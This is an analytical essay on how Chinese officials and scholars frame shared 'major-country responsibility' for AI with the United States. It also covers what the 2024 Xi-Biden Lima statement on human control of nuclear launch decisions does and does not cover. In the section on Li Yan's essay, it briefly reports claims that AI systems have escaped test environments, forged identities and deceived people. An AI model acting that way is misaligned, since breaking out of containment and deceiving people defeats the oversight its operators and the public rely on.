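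Guo's argument rests mostly on the word "as", which implies that rank is the reason to cooperate. But a manager who says that two people need to cooperate as the heads of neighbouring departments may mean only that it would be practical. AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* notes that Guo was confirming something Scott Bessent had already said about the talks. The ministry may just have wanted to present an agreement that Washington had announced first as the natural behaviour of two leading countries.

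Chinese state media then looked for support from people in the United States. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), an article in *China Daily*, the state's main English-language newspaper, repeated Guo's statement and included an interview with Zhiqun Zhu, a political scientist at Bucknell University in Pennsylvania. He said that the two biggest technological powers should take the lead in writing international rules for AI, though he thought that agreeing on where and how countries may use it would be "a tall order". The article also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, who had written that the two countries could reduce shared risks without broad trust or strategic alignment. Neither man works for Beijing, so the idea that leading states should lead on safety isn't only a Chinese slogan. Chan expects less of the two governments than a special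 responsibility would require. He says that they are well placed to act and would give up little by doing so.

In an interview shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said he wanted the two sides to hold a "race to the top" on safety and to "check brakes before setting off", according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi has used a similar image, of fitting good brakes before taking to the road. The image is an odd one for talks, since each country could check its own brakes without consulting the other. A race to the top doesn't strictly need talks either, but each government would have to see enough of the other's safety work to know that it was in a race.

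Two well-known Chinese figures had called for cooperation earlier in the year, before either government announced new talks. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Zhao Hai, who directs the international politics programme at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for the return of talks between officials ("Track 1" talks) at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. Concordia's summary includes no statement about duty from either of them. They belong with those who think the problem is shared, though they may simply have thought talks were useful.

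Neither Fu nor Zhao spoke for the government, so Beijing could let them make the proposal without asking Washington for anything itself. It is unknown whether anyone in Beijing planned it that way. The official dialogue had been frozen since the Geneva meeting of May 2024, and the two presidents agreed to restart it four months after Zhao's remarks.

### The duty as a reproach

On 25 June 2026 the online edition of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published Cui Yige's article *AI for good*, subtitled "Major countries should shoulder their responsibility". *AI for good* (2026) faults only the United States, although its subtitle refers to major countries in general. Cui begins with the agreement that Xi and Trump reached in May, then says that some American institutions, companies and politicians have since tried to "smear" China's AI industry and put up barriers to cooperation.

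Cui's experts call three American actions "old wine in a new bottle", a "China threat" story applied to AI. The American journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that an organisation called Build American AI hired a marketing firm to pay influencers, who praised American AI and presented China's as a threat to security, privacy, jobs and children. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of obtaining its data illegally. Several members of Congress introduced a bill to restrict work with Chinese research institutions. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University says the influencer campaigns are meant to push Washington towards sanctions and protect the market share of American companies.

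These examples are poor evidence that Washington has failed in a duty. A lobby group's advertising, a complaint by Anthropic and a bill that Congress hasn't passed are not acts of the American government. Cui does accuse the United States of politicising trade and technology and of "wantonly setting up technological barriers". That is closer to a charge against the government, but Cui gives few details.

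Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington needs to take concrete steps to deal with the "negative factors" it has introduced. In the same article, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety.

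Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, comes closest in Cui's article to explaining why a government that withholds chips would be neglecting a duty to manage the risks of AI. She says that governments which abuse the idea of security destroy the trust that technical cooperation needs, and so make it harder to agree on safety standards and risk assessment. This is a serious argument, since two governments that call each other thieves and saboteurs will probably not share details of a failed safety test. It is also a claim about consequences, so evidence could test it. If Chinese officials cut off safety exchanges each time Washington tightens its chip rules, Zhang is right about the effect. So far the record is mixed, because Xi still asked for coordination on AI safety three days after the November rules.

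An American official could reply that the controls are a way of managing risk, because fewer chips mean fewer organisations can train the most dangerous models. The White House also accuses Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American technology. Cui's experts would answer that this security argument is the pretext they object to. The dispute then depends on whether American officials believe the security case or use it as a cover for commercial advantage, and some of them probably do both. AFP reported in May that Beijing had itself blocked Meta, the American company behind Facebook, from buying an AI agent product with Chinese founders. If blocking technology deals breaches a major country's responsibility, the same criticism applies to China.

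Xi has made the reproach too, as well as newspapers and professors. On 17 July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be a global effort, and repeated China's objections to the "overstretching" of national security concerns (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). Cui's article had used almost the same phrase three weeks earlier. At the White House, Xi dropped the phrase and said only that he hoped the United States would treat Chinese companies fairly.

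### China as the one that leads

Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who heads its Institute for AI International Governance, has gone further than Xi or Guo in doubting that the Americans will do their part. In an interview published in *People's Daily* at the end of July 2026 and translated by Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy, he was asked whether any country besides China had made similar high-level declarations about AI or taken comparable action. Xue named the United Nations and UNESCO, but said that few states had done so. He described China and the United States as the two leading countries in AI, and said of the United States that "there is little reason to expect more from it in this area at present". In his view, this made China's leadership all the more important.

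By "this area" Xue meant global governance initiatives, so he wasn't saying that talks with Washington would be pointless. His doubts about American interest in global rules turned out to be reasonable. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. The same doubts about two-way contacts would have been too pessimistic, because the day before Trump's speech Bessent said that Washington had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other about AI.

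Xue gave a reason for China's duty that the other speakers leave out. In earlier industrial revolutions, he said, the leading countries had to work out for themselves how to live with the new technology, and China received it later, when it was mature. China is now among the leaders in AI, so it "has a responsibility to explore the way forward". This duty doesn't depend on having caused any danger. Deng Xiaoping held that China would serve the world mainly by developing itself. Xue says that a major country must also connect its development with everyone else's.

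When Xue describes what China is doing, he talks mostly about access. He says China's new World AI Cooperation Organization would put UN principles into practice, and Chinese companies would help poorer countries install AI systems. Yang recalled an Ethiopian who valued Chinese AI because it worked in Amharic, a language with more than 100 million speakers. Xue acknowledged that all this would create growth opportunities for Chinese firms. Helping can be a duty even when it is profitable, but China's record on access is weak evidence of how it would behave if its responsibility required a sacrifice.

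Xue's list of dangers has a different emphasis. He worries most about loss of control, especially an AI that keeps improving itself without human engineers. He thinks that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to build the largest models. Helping Ethiopia use AI would not stop an American or Chinese laboratory from building such a system. So China can lead alone on access to AI, but not on preventing loss of control, where Xue's own premises support talks with Washington.

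### One essay with all three versions

After the September summit, Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, wrote *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* (2026) ("The Washington meeting outlines a new way for China and the US to coexist in AI") for the Hong Kong news site HK01. The essay combines all of the positions above in a few paragraphs. (The Li Yan who wrote about Anthropic's Mythos model directs CICIR's president's office and seems to be a different person.)

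Li first quotes Xi's sentence from the White House in full and calls AI "a common responsibility" (共同的責任). Li also gives a reason for sharing the duty, which Xi's sentence lacked. AI systems have broken out of their test environments, forged identities and deceived people, Li writes, and no single country's regulators can catch every risk that crosses a border.

Li then says that a major country's responsibility lies partly in what it refrains from doing. A responsible country can't use core technology as a bargaining chip or cut the world's AI supply chains in the name of an overextended idea of national security. The essay doesn't name the United States there, but no reader would think of anyone else. In the next breath Li writes that China "has always" practised this responsibility, and lists the proof:

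- the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023
- a UN resolution on helping countries to build AI capacity
- China's own plan for such help
- the World AI Cooperation Organization
- a fund for countries of the Global South

These are all proposals, institutions or aid, and none limits what a Chinese laboratory may build, although controlling AI was half of the responsibility Xi described. Xue does say China brings in laws quickly when a problem appears. Domestic rules would have been much better evidence for Li's claim that China already does its part.

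The essay's argument holds together only because "responsibility" changes meaning from one paragraph to the next. In the call to share responsibility, the word means controlling dangerous systems. In the criticism of Washington, it means leaving trade and supply chains alone, and in the praise of China, it means helping poorer countries. A government could do well at one of these and badly at another. The United States could supervise its laboratories strictly while refusing to sell chips, and China could give AI to much of Africa while its companies release models that nobody can withdraw.

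| Speaker | Post | When and where | Words or position | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | President of China | 17 July 2026, Shanghai | Objects to "overstretching" national security | Reproach |
| Xi Jinping | President of China | 24 September 2026, White House | "capability and responsibility" | Shared |
| Guo Jiakun | Foreign Ministry spokesman | 19 May 2026, Beijing | "need to work together" | Shared, without the word "responsibility" |
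| Xie Feng | Ambassador to the United States | Before the May 2026 summit | "race to the top" on safety | Shared, by implication |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | February 2026, Munich | Cooperate on catastrophic risks | Shared, by implication |
| Zhao Hai | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | January 2026, Davos | Bring back official talks | Shared, by implication |
| Cui Yige | *People's Daily* Online | 25 June 2026 | American "smear" of China's AI industry | Reproach |
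| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University | Late July 2026, *People's Daily* | "little reason to expect more" from Washington | China leads alone |
| Li Yan | CICIR | After the September 2026 summit, HK01 | "a common responsibility" | All three |

*People's Daily* carried all three versions within about eleven weeks. Just before Trump's visit in May, it described AI safety as a challenge China and the United States share, alongside climate change. Cui's reproach followed in June, and Xue's interview in July. Party editors evidently see no conflict between them, and perhaps there isn't one if the talks are only about warnings and accidents. But a negotiator who followed Cui's article would ask for looser chip controls in return for cooperation on safety, while one who followed Xi's White House sentence would not.

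### How much dissent there is

None of these speakers calls the talk of responsibility a trap or flattery, or says that AI talks would mainly serve the United States. Some Chinese writers did react that way to Robert Zoellick's 2005 speech, but he was an American official telling China what it owed, and a Chinese scholar could reject that with little risk. In 2026 the statement is Xi's own, so a scholar who called it a trap would be implying that Xi had been fooled.

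Such a scholar would also have trouble finding a publisher. The Party or the state controls Xinhua, *People's Daily*, *China Daily* and *Global Times*. CICIR and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences are state institutions, Tsinghua is a public university, and censors remove criticism of Xi from Chinese websites. So these speakers' silence is weak evidence of what Chinese specialists believe, and it doesn't show how many others object in military journals, on social media or in private.

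Official sponsorship also makes agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Li's essay builds on Xi's sentence, so it adds reasons for the claim but not independent support. One of Yang's questions to Xue shows how the process works. It praised the Party for promptly proposing principles whenever a new technology spreads and invited Xue to find a consistent philosophy of governance behind this, which would have made it awkward to disagree. Xue replied that the Party "does not take a rigid approach" and is good at learning.

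Remarks that don't help the official line deserve more weight. Li writes that AI has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which calls to slow down grow louder while everyone speeds up, and neither side will pause first. That description includes China, and it fits poorly with the claim that China has always met its responsibility. Fu and Zhao also deserve some credit for asking for cooperation before there was a presidential agreement to endorse.

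Cai Cuihong of Fudan University comes closest to objecting. Cai supports exchanges on safety, but wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. This condition is a milder form of the old suspicion of Zoellick's speech, and it will matter most if American officials bring their own standards and ask China to adopt them.

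## What exactly did Xi and Biden agree in November 2024?

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 but signed nothing. Each government published its own account of the meeting, so finding out what the leaders agreed requires comparing the two accounts.

According to the White House readout (2024), Xi and Biden "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the potential risks carefully and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

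Both sentences come at the end of a paragraph about AI, but the nuclear sentence doesn't mention AI. Taken alone, it would rule out any automatic trigger, even a simple one without AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) added the reference to AI, reporting that humans should keep control "instead of AI". MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) gives the same interpretation and adds that China had never made such a statement before.

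### The Chinese texts

The Chinese readout also contains the nuclear sentence. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's English version, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), matches the American sentence word for word, except that the presidents "stressed the need" rather than "affirmed the need". In the Chinese version, which Han and Yang (2024) wrote for Xinhua, the last clause of a long sentence on AI is 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, literally that the two sides "should maintain human control of the decision on using nuclear weapons". Nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "stressed", and the nearest verb is 确认, "affirm", as in the American text.

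The Chinese readout leaves out the sentence on military AI and the American wording on AI risks and safety. It keeps the more agreeable parts of the paragraph, on international cooperation and "AI for good". About three and a half hours after the English readout, a ministry spokesperson issued a longer account that restored everything the readout had left out. The table compares the four texts.

| Subject | White House readout | Chinese Foreign Ministry readout in English | Han and Yang, in Chinese | Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) |
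|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk and safety | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Absent | Absent | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Nuclear decisions | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" | "stressed the need to maintain human control" | 应维持由人类控制 ("should maintain human control") | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" |
| Military AI | "prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Absent | "prudent and responsible attitude" |

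Beijing therefore accepted both American sentences, so the one on military AI was not Washington's embellishment. But Xinhua's Chinese report left that sentence out, perhaps deliberately or perhaps because an editor shortened the paragraph.

The Chinese readout of the Lima meeting lists seven lessons that Xi drew from the previous four years, and the last is that both countries should "shoulder the responsibilities of major countries". A different lesson mentions AI, alongside climate change, as a global challenge that needs both of them. By the same account, Biden said that the two governments had a responsibility to the world to keep their competition from turning into conflict. Neither government's text connects any of this to nuclear decisions. The Lima statement itself doesn't give the two leading AI states a special duty, and that reading draws on another part of the conversation.

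### How Beijing came to accept it

The principle was already American policy before Xi and Biden agreed on it. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control over nuclear weapons, and that Britain and France had done the same, according to The Japan Times (2024). "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," he said in Fox News' account. Dean invited China and Russia to match the commitment. The United States, Britain and France had set out the principle in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

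American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at Woodside, California, in November 2023, but the two governments described that agreement differently. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) pointed out that the White House wrote of talks to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety, while the Chinese statement listed AI among subjects for cooperation, such as counter-narcotics.

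Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American one. The other participants came from the US Commerce Department, four Chinese agencies concerned with technology, industry and planning, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither side's list includes anyone from a defence ministry.

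According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans raised concerns in Geneva about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In the Chinese account, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), Beijing protested against American restrictions on its AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. Geopolitechs saw "no agreement or material outcome". Neither account mentions nuclear weapons. Officials may have discussed them privately, but nothing on the public record suggests that the Geneva meeting led to the sentence agreed in Lima.

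That summer, Chhabra said every country should sign up to the American position on nuclear launches. The White House had already disclosed that China would not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Experts told GZERO that China had signalled at the UN that nuclear weapons should never be used and that humans should control powerful weapons, but that it avoided direct official statements on the question.

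China had a chance to endorse the principle alongside other states on 9 and 10 September 2024, when South Korea hosted a summit on responsible military AI in Seoul. Ministers and officials from more than 90 states attended, and 61 of those states supported the final document, the "Blueprint for Action", according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). China sent a delegation but did not endorse the document. It had backed a vaguer "call to action" at the first such summit in The Hague a year earlier, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. India and Israel did not endorse the Seoul document either, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), and the organisers had not invited Russia.

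Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, did not explain the decision when reporters asked, according to Fox News (2024). Several parts of the blueprint could explain it. The text published by REAIM (2024) has twenty points, and only part of one concerns nuclear weapons. The next point calls for strong controls to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring dangerous military AI, which a government under American chip controls could easily read as a defence of those controls. Another point acknowledges a declaration on military AI that Washington had sponsored and Beijing had not joined. So the refusal doesn't prove that China objected to human control over nuclear launches. But Beijing had also resisted a statement of that principle on its own, so the nuclear wording was probably part of the reason.

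Ma Shengkun, who led the Chinese delegation at the Seoul summit, said there that all countries, "especially the major powers", should adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). Almost the same phrase appeared in the White House readout two months later. This suggests that Chinese officials supplied some of the wording on military AI, which makes it odder that their own first readout left it out.

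Beijing seems to have given ground on the nuclear sentence. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms. He also mentions an October 2024 memorandum in which the Biden administration barred the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures. Washington had thus bound its own officials before asking Xi to join in, which may have helped.

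The wording is a better clue. The Seoul blueprint asked for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. In Lima, Xi accepted human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. He could do that without addressing the machines that supply a leader with information. The setting may also have mattered. Cai Cuihong later objected that China won't be folded into frameworks defined by the United States alone, an objection that applies better to a blueprint that followed Western wording than to a short text between two presidents.

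### Sullivan's explanation

After the meeting, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, how imminent the danger was. According to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan replied that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He described a long-term risk that "two significant nuclear powers and two countries with significant AI capability" might be unable to agree on basically anything in either field.

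Some newspapers reported this in grander terms. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* reported Sullivan as saying that the agreement acknowledged the two nuclear powers as "leaders in the emerging technology". His own phrase, "significant AI capability", would also fit several other countries. His reasoning resembles the argument Chinese scholars make, since he thought the two countries' capabilities made their failure to agree dangerous. But he presented this as a risk worth reducing, and did not say that being ahead in AI had given either government a duty.

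A few minutes later he did speak of a duty, but he assigned it to nuclear powers. "Responsible nuclear powers have an obligation to work towards further steps," he said, adding that whether China did so was up to China. Because that obligation comes from having nuclear weapons, it would also fall on Russia, Britain and France, whatever the state of their AI industries. The Chinese and American arsenals were far from equal. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, cited estimates of about 500 Chinese warheads in January 2024, up from 350 in 2021, compared with 3,708 American ones.

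Reporters also asked whether Beijing had changed its mind since Seoul. Sullivan referred them to the Chinese but hinted at an answer: "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

### One link in a long chain

A decision to use nuclear weapons depends on a system called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Satellites and radars watch for an attack. Computers and officers combine the signals and judge whether they are real. Staff prepare options, a leader chooses, and secure networks carry the order to submarines, bombers and missile units. Armed forces could use AI at any of these points, but the Lima statement covers only the leader's choice.

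To see how much that leaves open, suppose a country uses an AI model to sort the signals from its early-warning satellites, and the model mistakes sunlight on high clouds for the launch of five missiles. A Soviet satellite system made this kind of error in September 1983, without any AI, and the officer on duty correctly judged that the alarm was false. This time the officer believes the model and passes the warning up. The country's leader has perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles would land.

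The Lima wording would forbid the country from connecting the model to its missiles so that a warning launched them automatically. It would probably also forbid a program that launched them unless someone cancelled in time, though one could argue that the power to veto a launch is a form of human control.

The Lima statement allows everything else in the story. The model may raise the alarm, and the screen may show 99 per cent confidence without explaining it. Another program may draft a list of targets and recommend full retaliation. If the leader then gives the order, a human has made the decision, as the two presidents agreed, and the war would start by mistake without anyone breaching the statement.

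A hypothetical example shows why a human at the end of the chain is a limited safeguard. Suppose the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about one alarm in a thousand is real, and a sensible leader waits. During a crisis over Taiwan, the same leader might put the chance of an attack that day at one in a hundred. The same alarm then means about a 91 per cent chance that missiles are coming, although the system is no more accurate than before. Even a leader who reasons perfectly may therefore order a retaliation when there has been no attack.

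A false warning can lead a government to retaliate by mistake only if it launches on warning instead of waiting for warheads to explode. China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first would not prevent this, because a false warning looks exactly like the other side's first strike.

The Seoul wording would have covered more of the example, because a satellite warning is plainly critical to "informing" a nuclear decision. A government following that wording would need to involve people in judging the signal as well as in giving the order. An analyst who checked the warning against radar data that the model had never seen would provide real protection. But the blueprint doesn't define "involvement" either, and an officer who merely forwards the model's alarm is involved in some sense.

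The second Lima sentence does apply to the sensor model, because the model is military AI. Under it, both countries should weigh the risks and be prudent. A diplomat could cite it when asking how the other side tests its warning systems, but the other side wouldn't be obliged to answer.

Some uses of AI outside the launch decision could be just as dangerous. If software became good at finding submarines and mobile missiles, one government might come to believe it could destroy the other's nuclear forces in a single strike, and the other would then have a reason to fire early. The Lima statement does not cover such uses, and Chinese writers have since proposed extending it.

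### A principle without enforcement

Neither readout defines "human control". "Human" could mean the president, a general or a submarine captain with authority delegated in advance. "Use" presumably means firing, which would still allow a machine to put forces on alert. The agreement has no inspection provisions, no penalties, and no date for officials to meet and settle these questions.

An unsigned promise can still be legally binding. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, because it had intended to be bound. France had also named a specific act it would stop, and anyone could have noticed if it had resumed. Governments usually write that they "affirmed the need" for something, as Xi and Biden did, when they want to record an opinion without accepting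 an obligation. Sullivan called the result both an agreement and a set of "basic principles" to build on. The fairest description is a political commitment.

Verification would be very hard. Each country's inspectors would have to examine the software in the other's command system. Both militaries would be extremely reluctant to allow this, and engineers could change the code after the inspectors left.

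The principle may survive without inspection because it requires so little. Leaders already have strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war without them. They would be tempted to break the principle mainly if they feared that an enemy's first strike would kill them before anyone could order a reply. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to deal with that problem, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to complete the launch. China has a smaller arsenal than the United States, so it has more reason to worry about a disabling first strike. Xi's agreement therefore ruled out an option that Chinese planners might someday want, but it didn't require China to change anything it is known to be doing.

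American support for the principle was uncertain too, because Biden had two months left in office. When a reporter asked whether there was any assurance that Donald Trump would carry out the agreement on AI, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not."

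## How do Chinese writers use the Lima statement as a precedent?

Jake Sullivan couldn't guarantee that Donald Trump would keep to the Lima statement, but Chinese scholars have continued to base arguments on it. Some cite it as proof that the two rivals can agree about AI, or as a model for further red lines. Others treat it as a promise that still holds after a change of president in Washington, or as evidence that both powers behaved responsibly. The statement is a single sentence about nuclear weapons, so it may support only some of these uses.

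### Sun Chenghao's plan

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who bases the two countries' duty on their capabilities, has made the most detailed use of the Lima statement. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), which Sun's centre posted on 13 May, the day Trump landed in Beijing, he wrote that Xi and Biden had drawn "a clear red line" around military AI, above all in nuclear matters. He also called their consensus a foundation for managing the risks, first between the two countries and perhaps later worldwide.

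Sun is cautious about what can follow soon, because nuclear weapons are too sensitive for either side to be open about, verification is hard, and trust is low. He advises the two governments to promote and deepen the principle they already share before they attempt substantive military talks or technical cooperation. He sees an opening in Trump's wish to look like a peace president.

He proposes widening the consensus in two ways. China and the United States could persuade other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt the principle, and then promote joint statements at the United Nations. They could also extend the principle from nuclear weapons to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential", after scholars and retired officials have discussed in Track II talks which systems those are.

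In the Chinese edition of his centre's June report, Sun hopes that the principle will become a set of multilateral norms that are more inclusive and more binding (约束力). He also describes the other systems as conventional strategic weapons with deterrent power and enormous destructive force. The English edition omits both "binding" and "conventional", so English readers see a milder proposal.

Britain and France are odd first recruits, because they had already set out the principle with the United States in 2022. Of the three countries Sun names, only Russia would be new. Two months before Lima, China itself had declined to endorse a multilateral text containing the principle, which GZERO Media called a "noncommitment". Trump's opposition to global rules, reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), also makes the UN route harder, though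 a joint statement of principle is not regulation.

Something like Sun's first step has happened before. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. All five permanent members of the Security Council repeated the statement in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and Vladimir Putin soon began hinting at nuclear use. It is hard to see what restraint followed from the wider group's endorsement.

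### Limits at each step

Sun's plan for deepening the consensus is more original. The two sides would break down nuclear weapon systems, and the conflicts in which they might matter, into separate steps of deployment and decision, and look for the risk at each step. They would then agree on red lines. He rejects a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems (NC3) as unrealistic, and thinks both sides should consider the benefits of using AI there.

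In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of AI in American armaments on China–US strategic stability", 2025), Ding Yi of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University recommend that China use AI to improve its own warning and command systems. Better warning would give leaders more time and more accurate information, making a mistaken launch less likely. Ding and Jiang also report that American nuclear command already relies increasingly on expert systems and machine learning, so a ban would mean removing software already in use.

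Sun names no red lines of his own. The examples below would fit his method, and they show where the difficulties lie.

| Step | What AI might do | A possible limit | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Advise when to disperse missiles or raise the alert | A named officer approves every change of alert | Delay in a crisis |
| Warning | Sort satellite and radar signals | Officers check each alarm against a sensor the model has not used | Neither side wants to reveal its sensors |
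| Advice | Draft options for the leader | The software always presents waiting as an option | The other side can't see the screen |
| Order | Route the order to missile units | Two people authenticate it | Few, since nuclear forces commonly work this way |

Xi and Biden agreed on a limit at the end of this chain, where agreement is easiest. A limit closer to the sensors would do more to prevent a mistaken war, but each government would also have to change and reveal more. Sun's method is sound, but it leads directly to the subjects he says are too sensitive to discuss yet.

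That is probably why he assigns the work to Track II. His centre and the Brookings Institution have held fourteen rounds of such talks on AI and security since October 2019, so he is recommending a channel that his own colleagues run. Members of both delegations have written on the subject, including Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Scholars and retired officers can draft a limit without committing anyone, but they usually don't know how their own country's command system works, and those who do know aren't free to discuss it.

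In the second half of his essay, Sun leaves weapons aside and suggests talks on AI that escapes control, biological misuse, deepfakes and unemployment, along with joint projects in disaster forecasting and public health. He hopes that approaching AI through shared risk would turn two "technological competitors" into "co-risk bearers". None of this follows from Lima's sentence about nuclear launches, which supports his proposals here only as evidence that talks between the two governments on AI can produce a result.

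### Proof that rivals can agree

Other Chinese specialists mostly share Sun's view that Lima is a base to build on. Qi Haotian of Peking University calls it "an important political foundation" for controlling risk. (Both editions of the CISS report misdate the statement to December 2024.) According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan wants the talks to cover only a few high-risk subjects, including red lines for AI in nuclear command. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.

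Xiao Qian doesn't mention the Lima statement in her chapter of the CISS report. She says that some foundations for cooperation already exist, but the ones she describes are the Track II dialogues. Her subject is accidents that look like attacks, and a promise about who may order a nuclear launch does little to help with those.

State media use the statement as a milestone. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("World Weekly: a 'turning point' for China and the US in AI?"), from the state broadcaster's 央视新闻 (CCTV News), places it in a sequence from the 2023 summit and Geneva to the incident channel of September 2026. Its summary includes the pledge to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, which Xinhua's Chinese report had left out two years earlier.

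Presenting the Lima agreement as a result of the Geneva talks suggests that dialogue leads to agreement. Concordia AI writes that the talks "produced" the agreement, though nothing public about Geneva supports this. If the Lima sentence came mainly from the presidents and their closest staff, it is evidence that summits are useful, but much weaker evidence that meetings of officials are.

Still, the agreement was real and Beijing did change its position, which Nover describes as a big victory for Biden. A government can find it awkward to accept a statement that the other side proposed first, even if the statement changes nothing in its missile force.

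The Lima statement also contradicted a Chinese forecast. After the 2023 summit, Tsinghua researchers predicted that the two countries would get further on subjects such as crime and terrorism than on defence, according to *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, translated by the American think tank CSIS. A year later, the two presidents' most specific agreement on AI concerned nuclear weapons. One likely reason is that the sentence on nuclear weapons didn't require either country to share information, while cooperation against criminals would require them to share a lot. This is some reason to doubt the usual advice, which Sun repeats, that civilian subjects offer more room for agreement.

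### Can a cheap promise support an expensive one?

As far as outsiders know, the Lima statement didn't require either military to give up anything. Sun wants to build on it with limits that would require concessions, such as rules for conventional strategic weapons. Such rules might cover the DF-17, a hypersonic missile that China paraded as a conventional weapon in 2019.

A promise is weak evidence of a government's intentions if a government with different intentions would probably have made it too. Suppose Washington sees a 30 per cent chance that Beijing would accept a limit that required it to give up military capability. A government willing to accept such a limit would almost certainly endorse the Lima statement, say with 95 per cent probability. A government that would refuse every such limit would probably endorse it too, say with 90 per cent probability, because it would give up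 nothing by doing so. After Lima, Washington's estimate should therefore rise from 30 per cent to about 31.

If the sentence had been so demanding that an unwilling government would accept it only one time in five, the estimate would have risen to about 67 per cent. The numbers are invented, and Beijing could make the same calculation about Washington. But the gap between 31 and 67 per cent roughly illustrates how much weaker the Lima statement is as evidence than some Chinese writers would like it to be.

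An agreement that requires little of either side can still help by giving officials a text to start from. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline, and in August they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The hotline didn't cause the treaty, since fear after the Cuban missile crisis prompted both. Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought preceded a 1987 treaty that required both countries to destroy a whole class of missiles. The two treaties required more than the earlier agreements, and each side could check that the other was complying. Aircraft could pick up the debris of a nuclear test, and inspectors could watch the missiles being cut up.

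Ding and Jiang explain that military AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Inspectors have traditionally checked nuclear material, test sites and launchers, which are hard to hide. Military AI is largely software, which can sit in an ordinary data centre and may be unintelligible even to an inspector with full access. Ding and Jiang also say that arms control agreements work better with fewer participants. They are referring to the many companies that now build military AI, but their point is also a reason not to bring in more states before China and the United States have settled any harder questions between themselves.

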